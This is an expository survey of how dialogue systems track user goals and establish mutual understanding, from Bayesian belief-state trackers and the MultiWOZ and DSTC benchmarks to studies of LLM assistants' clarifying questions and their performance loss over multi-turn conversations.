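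Imagine that the Lisbon user is planning the trip over a bad phone line and that only two budgets are possible. The system was certain of 2,000 euros, but it allows a 10% chance that the user has since lowered the budget to 1,500. Its belief in 1,500 therefore starts at 0.1. The recognizer now reports a correction to 1,500. It would produce that report with probability 0.8 if the user wanted 1,500, and with probability 0.2 if the user still wanted 2,000. The new belief in 1,500 is

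(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

The system asks whether the budget is 1,500 euros and hears "yes". The likelihoods are now 0.95 and 0.05, because "yes" and "no" are easy to tell apart. Assuming that the user hasn't changed the budget again in the meantime, the belief becomes

(0.95 × 0.31) / (0.95 × 0.31 + 0.05 × 0.69) ≈ 0.89.

After the correction alone, the system still assigns a higher probability to 2,000. This is a reasonable conclusion from an unreliable report, though a user would see it as a relapse. Typed text is far more reliable, and with likelihoods of 0.99 and 0.01, the correction alone would have raised the system's belief in the corrected value from 0.1 to 0.92.

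The belief state also helps the system decide whether to act or ask. Suppose booking on the wrong budget would cost the user 100 euros, while one more question would settle the matter but annoy the user as much as losing 2 euros. If the system's belief that it has the right budget is 0.89, booking has an expected loss of about 11 euros, so the system should ask. Booking becomes the better choice only when the belief is above 0.98. That threshold is a numerical version of Clark and Schaefer's grounding criterion, at least from the system's side.

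The calculation quickly becomes too large to do exactly, as Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) explain in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*. Ten details with ten possible values each give ten billion possible goals. Practical systems used approximations, such as tracking each detail separately or grouping goals that the conversation had not yet distinguished.

A belief state is also not common ground. The user can't see the 0.89 and doesn't know that the system is still uncertain. A system could assign a 95% probability to the user wanting refundable hotels even if the user has never agreed to a booking.

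### Testing the trackers

Dialog state tracking is the task of estimating the user's goal from the dialogue so far. Research groups had tested their methods on different tasks with different measures, so nobody could compare the results directly. The Dialog State Tracking Challenges gave every group the same recorded conversations. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Henderson and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the first three challenges. The first used 15,000 dialogues between bus passengers in Pittsburgh and several telephone systems. The next two used 5,510 calls in which paid crowdworkers looked for restaurants and other places that met given conditions.

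The trackers filled in slots, fields such as area, price range and type of food. In one illustration, the system asks a caller for a part of town, and the caller replies "the north uh area". The system's first guess is North African food, but the tracker keeps the correct reading as a second possibility. When the caller then asks for a cheap place in the north, the correct reading becomes the most likely. A tracker that kept only its first guess would have carried the wrong type of food into the next turn.

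In the first challenge, callers almost never changed their goals, so a tracker could safely give weight to values it had recognized several times. In the second, callers changed their goals in about 40% of dialogs. A tracker that relied heavily on earlier turns would then keep values the caller had withdrawn, but relying heavily on the latest turn could make it lose a correct value because of one misrecognized word.

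The second challenge drew 31 entries from nine research groups, according to Henderson, Thomson and Williams in *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge*. The best trackers reached about 78% accuracy, and a carefully tuned set of handwritten rules reached 72%. No tracker could have exceeded 85%, because the speech and language components had not passed on the right information in the remaining cases. More than half of the best trackers' errors therefore came from those components, not from tracking. No method was best on every measure, and Smith, in *Comparative Error Analysis of Dialog State Tracking*, found that different approaches produced different mixes of errors.

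In 2018, Budzianowski and colleagues released MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 typed conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services in Cambridge, England. A person played the assistant (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*). Typing removed the speech errors, but the conversations were harder to track because each could cover several services, and a detail from one service could matter for another, as when a user wants a taxi to the restaurant they have just booked.

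The standard score on MultiWOZ was joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which the tracker has every slot right. This is a strict measure, since a tracker that gets each of ten independent slots right 98% of the time gets all ten right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). TRADE, a well-known tracker by Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019), got about 97% of individual slots right but had a joint goal accuracy of about 49%.

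If TRADE's errors had been independent across the 30 slots, its joint score would have been only about 39%, so the errors must have been concentrated in some turns. This is probably partly because the state accumulates over the conversation, so a wrong restaurant at turn 3 also makes turns 4, 5 and 6 wrong unless something corrects it. Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. Eric, Goel and colleagues changed more than 32% of the state annotations when they rechecked the data for *MultiWOZ 2.1*.

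### Chatbots that contradict themselves

State trackers recorded what the user wanted but did little to check whether the system's own statements agreed with one another. This hardly mattered for a timetable service, but it was a serious problem for open-ended chatbots, which could say they had two children and then, a few messages later, that they had none.

Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) created PersonaChat to help chatbots keep a stable character. They paired crowdworkers, gave each a profile of a few sentences about things like pets, jobs and hobbies, and asked them to get to know each other in character. A model trained on these conversations receives a profile along with the dialogue so far, so the profile resembles today's system prompt. But a model given a profile can still contradict it.

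Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2019) used natural language inference to detect disagreements. This is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their Dialogue NLI dataset contains about 310,000 pairs of sentences based on PersonaChat. For example, "I have a dog" and "I've never owned a pet" would count as a contradiction. The researchers trained a classifier on the pairs and used it to rerank a chatbot's candidate replies, moving down those that contradicted its profile.

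Contradictions in real conversations often depend on more than two isolated sentences. For the DECODE dataset, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to continue existing dialogues with a message that contradicted something the same speaker had written earlier. They also collected contradictions from conversations between people and chatbots. They then compared a detector that read the whole conversation as a single text with one that checked the latest message against each of the speaker's earlier messages in turn. The message-by-message detector performed better on the chatbot conversations, which differed from its training data. Tracking who said what and treating each message as a separate commitment evidently helped.

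These datasets have no equivalent of Hamblin's open withdrawal. A chatbot that admits and corrects an earlier mistake also produces two conflicting sentences, so a detector that looks only for conflict would penalize it. In the Lisbon trip example, the detector would penalize the assistant for openly correcting a mistake about visas.

### Acting from the transcript

Language models replaced explicit tracking in stages. Researchers first trained models to write out the belief state as text and then use it to produce a reply. General-purpose models can skip that step and act directly on the conversation so far.

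This greatly expanded what users can say. A slot-based system can record a vegetarian diet only if a designer has provided a field for it. It has no field for a passing mention of cat hair on the couch, which makes lilies a bad suggestion because they are poisonous to cats, or for an instruction to change nothing until the user returns from lunch. A language model can use all of these, as well as its own promises, because they are all in the transcript.

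Systems that rely on a transcript no longer replace old values with new ones. In a slot record, a new budget of 1,500 overwrites the old one of 2,000, so the system returns to the old budget only if the tracker makes a mistake, whereas a transcript keeps both figures. Dokme and Heck (2026) tested eight language models in *Lost with a Map* and found that after a user changed a value, both the old and new values continued to influence what the model did. Developers have also lost a record they could inspect to see what the system thought the user wanted, and a measure of doubt that could trigger a question.

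Trackers also make mistakes, so putting one back doesn't solve everything. Dokme and Heck compared two ways of correcting a model's database searches. One used a trained tracker to reconstruct the full state, and the other made selective edits to the model's search. Users' tasks succeeded about equally often with both, but the tracker made roughly nine times as many harmful corrections. Other researchers have tried adding different kinds of explicit record to current models.

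The older systems had also dropped parts of grounding theory before language models replaced them. The trackers in the restaurant challenges mainly recorded what the user was looking for, such as a budget and a type of food. They had no field for an offer the user had never answered, so a tracker could get a perfect score without recording one.

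## Do today's assistants check that they and the user understand each other?

A language model that works from the transcript keeps no record of its uncertainty. It can still check its understanding as the speakers in Clark and Schaefer's recordings did, such as by asking which boy the partner means or repeating a number back. Several research groups have counted how often models do this, and most found that they rarely do.

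An assistant that rarely asks for clarification isn't necessarily failing, because people don't ask very often either. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a study of British conversations in which about 3.5% of turns led to a request for clarification, and another study in which the figure was between 3% and 6%. Checking whether an assistant asks when something is missing is more useful than counting its requests.

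### A model in the expert's place

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's messages with those people wrote at the same points in 300 written conversations. The conversations were emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations, and the expert in each was the supporter, teacher or persuader. For every message the expert wrote, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and told it to reply as the expert.

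One study counted three grounding acts. A clarifying question checks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood, and an acknowledgment only signals understanding. In one lesson, a student said that being leader of the class is like being president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulated the student on the responsibility.

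Averaged over three acts (follow-ups, acknowledgments and clarifying questions), GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one than the experts' messages. GPT-3.5 asked no clarifying questions in the emotional support and charity conversations. It also rarely used the acts at the same moments as the experts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored about 0.1 for follow-ups and acknowledgments and about 0 for clarifying questions. People scored nearly 0.4 against each other on the emotional support conversations, so even they often disagree about when to ask.

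The researchers then told GPT-3.5 to ask questions when necessary. In the emotional support conversations, the share of its messages with a follow-up question rose from 11% to 42%, above the human supporters' 28%. It asked few clarifying questions, and still not at the points where people asked them.

### The effect of preference training

Developers usually train a chat model in two stages after it has learned from large amounts of text. The model first learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training then makes it more likely to give the kinds of replies that raters preferred. To test the effect of each stage, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues put Mistral 7B, a small open model, through both and repeated their simulation with ten saved versions from each. The model's agreement with people about when to use each of the three acts did not clearly change during imitation training,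 but it steadily got worse during preference training.

In this model, follow-up questions dropped from 20% of messages to 16%, but acknowledgments rose from 12% to 19%, above the human rate of 13%. In a second group of models, which other researchers had trained on human feedback, the overall rate of grounding acts fell by an average of 7% with one method of preference training and 12% with another.

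The training data may help explain why assistants fail to check understanding. In the preference data for the Mistral model, 18% of the rejected replies contained a question, compared with 14% of the preferred ones. Raters usually compare single replies, and a question looks incomplete next to an answer because its benefit comes a turn later. At least for this failure, the data support the explanation that models learn too much from single exchanges.

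### Assistants in real use

Two years later, in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh and colleagues studied records of actual use from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. After checking GPT-4o-mini's labels against their own on a small sample, they used it to label each message.

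Their scheme divides grounding acts into three groups. The examples here are from the Lisbon trip.

| Group | Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing | Acknowledgment | "Understood, 1,500 euros" |
| Advancing | Follow-up | "Would you like a restaurant for the second evening too?" |
| Disambiguating | Clarification | "Is that 1,500 euros per person?" |
| Disambiguating | Overresponse | The assistant adds a packing list nobody asked for |
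| Addressing a failure | Repair | "No, I meant the first evening" |
| Addressing a failure | Reformulation | The user makes the same request in other words |
| Addressing a failure | Restart | The user opens a new chat and tries again |

An overresponse belongs with the disambiguating acts because it covers several things the user might have meant, though it does so inefficiently.

In the two sets of AI conversations, users clarified three times as often as assistants (6% of turns compared with 2%) and followed up about sixteen times as often. The difference in roles explains part of the gap in follow-ups, because a user's request such as "Can you make it longer?" counts as one. But in MultiWOZ, where people played the assistant, users followed up only 1.7 times as often as assistants.

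The AI assistants' low rate of clarification is less worrying than it looks, because the human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. The two groups differed more in how often they gave more than the user had asked for, which the AI assistants did in 45% of their turns and the human assistants in 5%. Users also had to repair a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to an AI, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ. Among WildChat users with several sessions, about one session in ten was a new attempt at something they had tried within the past half hour. Some of the gap between AI and human assistants must come from the tasks, since booking a restaurant in Cambridge is easier to explain than much of what people ask of a chatbot.

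### Does one misunderstanding lead to another?

In WildChat, the chance that a user's message addressed a failure was 0.12 at first, but 0.30 if the user's previous message had also addressed one. In Bing Chat, the corresponding figures were 0.08 and 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding and take it as a reason to intervene early.

These figures are correlations, and differences in task difficulty alone could produce them. Suppose that 60% of conversations are about tasks so easy that the user never corrects the assistant. In the other 40%, the user corrects 30% of replies, regardless of what happened earlier. Users then correct 0.4 × 0.30 = 12% of first replies overall. But a user who has just made a correction must be in one of the hard conversations, so the chance that they correct the next reply is 30%. These percentages match the WildChat numbers, even though no misunderstanding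 in this example causes another.

Successful exchanges cluster in the same way. The chance that a message advanced the conversation rose from 0.32 to 0.47 after another such message. Lasting differences between tasks or users could explain this. One misunderstanding may still cause others, for example because the wrong answer stays in the transcript. To show that, researchers would have to introduce an early misunderstanding into some conversations about a task but not into others about the same task, and compare what follows.

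### RIFTS

To test newer models, Shaikh and colleagues first trained a forecaster, a small model that reads only the user's message and predicts the kind of grounding act in the user's next message. This is difficult without seeing the assistant's reply. The forecaster scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

They then built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat, using forecasts that had proved correct to select them. In RIFTS, the assistant should ask a clarifying question if the user is likely to run into trouble or ambiguity, ask a follow-up question if the user is likely to build on the reply, and otherwise just answer.

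The models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was needed. Since roughly a quarter of the tasks need no question, a program that never asked anything would score about the same.

Some replies that fail on RIFTS are reasonable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing clarification, so an assistant that lists the common causes fails, even though that's a sensible first answer to a stranger. The benchmark also reflects where users had trouble with the particular OpenAI models used in WildChat.

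The researchers raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to 54% by adding instructions to its prompt based on the forecaster's predictions. The model is instructed to ask for clarification if the forecaster predicts trouble or ambiguity, and to follow up if it predicts that the user will build on the reply. The researchers used separate forecasters to build the test and trigger the prompt, but trained both in the same way on WildChat, so the prompt may help less on requests from other sources.

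### Acknowledging something and using it later

An assistant can easily write "Understood", so the word is weak evidence that it understood the user. In WildChat and Bing Chat conversations, assistants often acknowledged what users said while users kept correcting them. Checking whether an assistant can use what it has acknowledged is a better test of common ground.

In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work found models able to acknowledge recent information appropriately. Their benchmark, IndiRef, tests whether models can use information later in a conversation. It has 400 questions about two sets of dialogues between people, one in which partners try to find each other in a simulated building and one in which they look for differences between two pictures. The questions identify things by their relation to something else, as people do in conversation.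 For example, when the partners have talked about several sofas, a question may be about the color of the sofa in the room in front of the bathroom.

The models received the entire dialogue as input. On the building dialogues, the best overall performer, Gemma 2 27B, answered between 26% and 56% of questions correctly, depending on the question type. People scored 87.5% in a validation study of the benchmark. The models often confused which speaker had contributed what, including whose experience "your" or "my" referred to.

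When the researchers added worked examples and told Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish between the speakers, its scores on the building dialogues rose from 20–44% to 34–58%. This suggests the model had scored low partly because it wasn't using an ability it already had. All the models tested were small and open, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

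Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a larger model with live partners on a task similar to the tangram experiment. A helper sees a pattern of four blocks, and a worker has to build it from 24 similar pieces. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1, half as helper and half as worker, and solved four puzzles that reused the same pieces. In half the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's board.

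Human pairs usually improve with practice in such experiments, but the pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 became no more accurate over the four puzzles. People shortened their descriptions to "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". The clearest adaptation was by people, some of whom began using the ID numbers that the model gave the pieces.

When two people work together without a shared view of the board, they talk more to make up for it. When a person worked with GPT-4.1, clarifications and repairs were less common without the shared view, although the pairs made more mistakes. When one worker asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next piece. In another pair, the person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction when the same piece came up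 in the next puzzle. The study tested only one model, with ten people in each combination of role and view, and weak image recognition may account for some of the errors.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short dialogues with simulated users, some of whom answered vaguely, contradicted themselves or refused to answer. At each turn, the model had to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. Models became more likely to answer too soon as the conversation went on. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 78% of the time at the first turn and 56% at the third, and the small Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 87% to 21%.

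Some of the models that were good at asking for missing details kept asking after the user had provided them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly between asking and answering 95% of the time with vague users, but only 37% of the time with users who had just supplied exactly what it needed. Qwen 2.5 7B had the opposite problem, choosing correctly 37% of the time with vague users and 97% of the time with precise ones. Each model seems to favour either asking or answering in general, and to respond too little to what the user has just written. Luo and colleagues got much better results from small models by adding a record of which details the user had supplied, left out or contradicted, much like the slots in older dialogue systems.

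*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) describes AskBench, a benchmark that removes details from medical, mathematical and other exam questions and lets the model ask a simulated user for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 obtained every missing detail before answering in only about 12% of cases. They still answered 57% and 50% of the questions correctly, so many of the details were either unnecessary or easy to guess.

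These models date from 2025. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested later models on requests based on real messages to a commercial assistant. They started with complete requests, such as one to summarize an article in five bullet points focusing on its economic implications. They then wrote two vaguer versions of each. The first made the goal unclear but kept the other details ("Work on this article"). The second also left out details ("Help me work on this article"). GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 11% of the vaguest versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 4%. When only the goal was unclear, GPT-5.4 asked less than 2% of the time.

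The researchers also tried to make an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more. The table shows how often it asked a question.

| Version of the model | Goal unclear | Goal unclear and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After training on when and what to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

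With the prompt, the model asked questions about as often when the request was complete as when it was vague, but training taught it to tell the two apart. The training method compares several possible questions at the same point in a conversation and rewards those that bring out missing information and lead to a better final answer. However, the simulated users always answered relevant questions, and real users may be less patient.

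Assistants that carry out tasks sometimes ask more questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right (2026)* tested three models on office tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through their work, by which time they might already have acted on a wrong guess.

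The tests differ too much to show a trend over time, and the newest models they cover are no longer the latest from those companies. Still, as of early 2026, there is little sign that the gap has narrowed for ordinary chat requests without special training. That training works well on a mid-sized model, which suggests that the main obstacle is what developers reward.

### Do users want to be asked?

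Assistants may rarely ask questions partly because users would rather have an answer. An answer can also serve as grounding, as when the Lisbon assistant showed that it had registered the new budget by sending a cheaper plan. If the assistant guesses wrong, the user can correct it, which may take less effort than answering three questions first. Guessing would then fit Clark and Brennan's principle that people minimize their combined effort.

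An assistant can also state its assumption and go ahead, for example by writing "I've taken 1,500 euros as the total for all four of you." *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that research and write long reports, distinguishes this from asking a question and from failing to notice that anything is missing. Zhang and colleagues' rates of asking depend only on whether the model's first reply asks or answers, so a stated assumption counts the same as a silent guess. But stating an assumption is not enough when the next step is hard to undo, because the assistant may have already paid for the hotels by the time the user reads "I've assumed you want the hotels booked."

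The preference data for the Mistral model are weak evidence about what users want, because they were synthetic and compared single replies. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 180 people using an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half first answered two clarifying questions. They reported being more satisfied and feeling better understood than the rest, but the assistant had also tailored its replies to their answers, which may account for some of the difference.

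The questions also made people less careful. Each participant received three replies that the researchers had prepared in advance, two of which were designed to break a stated requirement. Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a reply and accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, compared with 81 seconds and 39% for the others.

Participants were more likely to miss a mistake when it concerned a subject the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of replies with such a mistake, compared with 43% of replies with a mistake elsewhere. In the smart lock task, for instance, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one they could install but that would arrive a week after the deadline. Participants seem to have assumed from the question that the assistant understood everything they needed from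 the installation, including the date.

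## How much do assistants lose as a task unfolds over several turns?

An assistant that answers too early can still get the task right if it uses the details the user adds later. To measure how often this happens, researchers give a model the same task twice, once in a single message and once spread over a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known comparison, and several later studies reuse its tasks.

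### Cutting an instruction into pieces

Laban and colleagues started with complete instructions from existing benchmarks. One is a word problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60 for a snowball fight. A language model split each instruction into facts and rewrote each fact as something a user might type. The first piece always gives the goal ("How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"), and the others have to make sense in any order.

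The researchers then tested each instruction ten times whole, ten times with all the pieces in one message, and ten times with the pieces shuffled. They dropped an instruction if either cut-up version scored less than 80% of the whole version's score. They also read and edited every instruction by hand.

The main experiment compared three conditions:

- **Full:** the model receives the original instruction in one message.
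- **Concatenated:** it receives all the pieces in one message, as a list.
- **Piecemeal:** it receives at most one piece per turn and replies each time.

In the piecemeal condition, another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has the whole instruction and the conversation so far, and it chooses the piece that best fits the last reply. For instance, if the tested model asks how fast Jay makes snowballs, the simulated user can provide that detail. The tested model gets no warning that details will be missing.

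The model's score is the best of all its attempts at an answer. This rule favors the piecemeal condition, where the model may get several tries instead of one.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school math problems, captioning tables, and summarizing about twenty documents. Each of the 15 models attempted every instruction ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations. All the tasks needed fewer than 20,000 tokens, so the models weren't running out of space in their context windows.

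### The average loss

On average, models scored 39% lower in the piecemeal condition than in the full condition, and every model did worse on every task. GPT-4.1 was typical, with an average loss of 38%:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Piecemeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
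| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

In the concatenated condition, models received all the pieces at once and kept 95% of their full score, so cutting up the instructions did little damage through lost facts or bad wording. That figure is slightly high because the researchers had already dropped the instructions that suffered most from cutting. But the piecemeal condition used the same remaining pieces, so rewording can't explain why models did so much worse there. The cause must be spreading the pieces over several turns, which also fills the transcript with the model's own earlier replies.

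Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better. OpenAI's o3 lost 36% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39%.

Assistants can do some tasks just as well over several turns. Laban and colleagues gave two models a German document to translate, two sentences at a time, and neither did worse than when it received the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation unchanged, whereas a new fact about Jay's snowballs changes the whole answer.

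Scores also varied with the timing of the first answer. In the Python and math conversations, the average score was 31 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the habit of answering instead of asking lowers scores.

### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall because a model does somewhat worse every time, or because it does well in some runs and badly in others. Laban and colleagues distinguish these with two measures. For the set S of scores from repeated runs of one instruction:

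- Aptitude is A = P₉₀(S), the 90th percentile, which shows how well the model does in its best runs.
- Unreliability is U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S), the distance between its best and worst runs.

Suppose a model summarizes the same documents ten times in each condition. The table gives invented scores for the full condition and two possible sets of scores for the piecemeal condition.

| | Ten scores in order | Average | A | U |
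|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 88 | 95 | 15 |
| Piecemeal, less reliable | 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90 | 55 | 90 | 70 |
| Piecemeal, less able | 47, 47, 52, 52, 57, 57, 57, 57, 62, 62 | 55 | 62 | 15 |

With ten scores, the 90th percentile lies between the two highest and the 10th between the two lowest. The two scores in each pair are equal here, so the percentiles can be read from the list. In the less reliable case, A is 90 and U is 90 − 20 = 70. The average falls by 33 points in both piecemeal cases. In the less reliable one, though, the model can still write a good summary but often doesn't.

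The actual results were much closer to the first case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction ended up about 50 points apart.

This result partly follows from how the measures work. In four of the six tasks, a run scores either 0 or 100. If a model used to solve an instruction in ten runs out of ten and now solves it in six, its 90th percentile stays at 100 and its 10th falls from 100 to 0. The whole loss then counts as unreliability, although one could equally say the model has become worse at the task. Still, the result shows that models can often solve a task given in pieces, so starting again may help. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to collect their requirements into one message and open a new chat.

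Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, doesn't solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 3 points in the full condition but 30 in the piecemeal condition, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains at this setting, and one different word early on can change the rest of a conversation.

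Reliability also drops within very few turns. The researchers took 31 instructions that had eight pieces each and grouped the pieces into one to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight, so more than half of the increase came with the move from one message to two.

### What restating recovers

If assistants do worse because information is scattered through the conversation, repeating it should help. Laban and colleagues tested this in two ways on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. In one, the user added a final message that repeated all the information given so far. In the other, each new message repeated the information from all the earlier ones.

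| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Piecemeal | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Piecemeal, with a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Piecemeal, repeating at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss. Repeating at every turn recovered 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o, but it is more practical because software can't predict which message will be the last. The recap also included a statement that the model's earlier answers were wrong, which a real user might not know.

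After the recap, the model has all the facts in one message, as in the concatenated condition, yet it scores 14 to 18 points lower. Scattered facts can't explain this remaining loss, so something else in the earlier conversation must be lowering the score.

A system prompt telling GPT-4o that the user might leave out details and that it could ask for them raised its average only slightly, from 59.1 to 60.2.

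### Users who change their minds

The users in this experiment add facts but never withdraw any. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also includes users who revise a detail or switch to a related task. For example, a user looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan, change New York to Brooklyn, or move on to booking a table.

The researchers took an existing benchmark task as the user's final request, then invented earlier requests and details that could have led up to it. This let them score the last reply with the benchmark's own answer key. The table shows results for GPT-5.5 in conversations where each kind of change occurs twice.

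| What happens in the conversation | Math problems | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one complete message | 99.0 | 80.0 |
| The user adds details | 96.0 | 76.0 |
| The user revises details | 97.0 | 77.0 |
| The user switches tasks | 87.5 | 65.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 |

GPT-5.5 handled revised details well but did much worse when a new task relied on details from the old one. With all three kinds of change, its score also fell from 65 to 57 on a web research benchmark and from 86 to 80 on a programming one. The samples were small (200 math problems, 100 database queries, 100 research questions and 50 programming tasks), so differences of a few points mean little. Three other models, including GPT-5.1, scored zero on the programming tasks once requests changed. GPT-5.1 tended to run out of tool calls, so its zero doesn't show that it misunderstood the user.

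After each turn of the math conversations, Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 96% of the time after two revised details but only 82% after two task switches. They also gave GPT-5.5 a correct statement of the user's current request at every turn. On database queries with task switches, this raised its score from 65 to 75, still short of the 80 it got from a single message. Some of the loss therefore comes from losing track of the request, and some from failing to act on it correctly.

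Models can do worse over several turns even when the user's requirements stay the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, gave eight models 414 of the original split-up tasks. The models averaged 91.7 when the whole task came in one message and 55.4 when it came in pieces. When the user also asked two questions about one of the requirements, such as why the number of bags of onions mattered, the average fell to 51.0. When the user instead proposed a change and then confirmed it, the average was 49.9, so changing a requirement lowered the average only slightly more than asking about it did.

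### When the assistant also has to search

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they reply, and the conversation affects what they search for. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) adapted the cut-up method to 750 questions that require combining several facts. The study tested ten models in 1.5 million simulated conversations, using seven search methods and also no search at all. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 by how closely their wording matched the correct answer.

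Scores were 11.7% lower in the piecemeal condition than in the full condition when the search used everything the user had written so far, and 16.3% lower when it used only the latest message. Both losses are much smaller than the 39% in the original experiment, though the tasks and scoring were different.

The concatenated condition also gave a different result here. Averaged over the seven search methods, rewording the question lowered scores by 5.8 points, and spreading it over turns recovered 0.6. Plain keyword search fell 11.7 points with rewording, then recovered 5.2 in the piecemeal condition, where every turn gave it another chance to find the right document. Rewording lowered scores by only 1.4 to 2.8 points for three methods that first used a language model to pick out names or keywords.

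Repeated searching can mask the loss caused by spreading a task over several turns. Handa and Azad therefore compared full and piecemeal conversations in which the search had found every necessary passage. The piecemeal ones still scored 11.6 points lower, which means the models were worse at combining evidence that arrived over several turns.

Unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 points to 19.7, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. Without any search, however, good and bad runs declined by about the same amount, roughly 4 points, so assistants can do worse over several turns without becoming less reliable.

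Restating worked better than in the original experiment, but only with some search methods. With the three methods that pick out names or keywords, a final recap recovered 92% to 123% of the loss (above 100%, the model did better than with the original question). With the other four, it recovered 7% to 39%. A developer who adds recaps to an assistant therefore also has to check that its search method works with them.

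### Tests of particular skills

Other benchmarks test particular skills over a conversation, usually without a matching single-message version. MultiChallenge, from Scale AI's research group, tests four: keeping to earlier instructions, using facts the user mentioned in passing, staying consistent with earlier replies, and editing successive versions of a text (Gupta and Siegel, *MultiChallenge Update*). In the updated results from Scale Labs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.7%, GPT-5.1 Thinking 63.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking 59.0%.

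Those models are now about a year old. Their scores also don't measure how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because Scale Labs kept a test conversation only if at least three of six models from 2024 failed it. The benchmark is more useful for comparing generations of models. Gemini's score nearly doubled from the earliest version tested to the latest, while GPT-5.1 Thinking was only 0.2 points ahead of GPT-5 Thinking.

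*Multi-IF* (2024) adds instructions over three turns, such as limits on length or format, and uses a program to check whether the replies follow them. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 88% at the first turn and 71% at the third. Some of that decline is expected, because a third-turn reply has to satisfy more instructions at once. *SysBench* (2024) tests whether a model keeps following the rules in its system prompt over several user turns.

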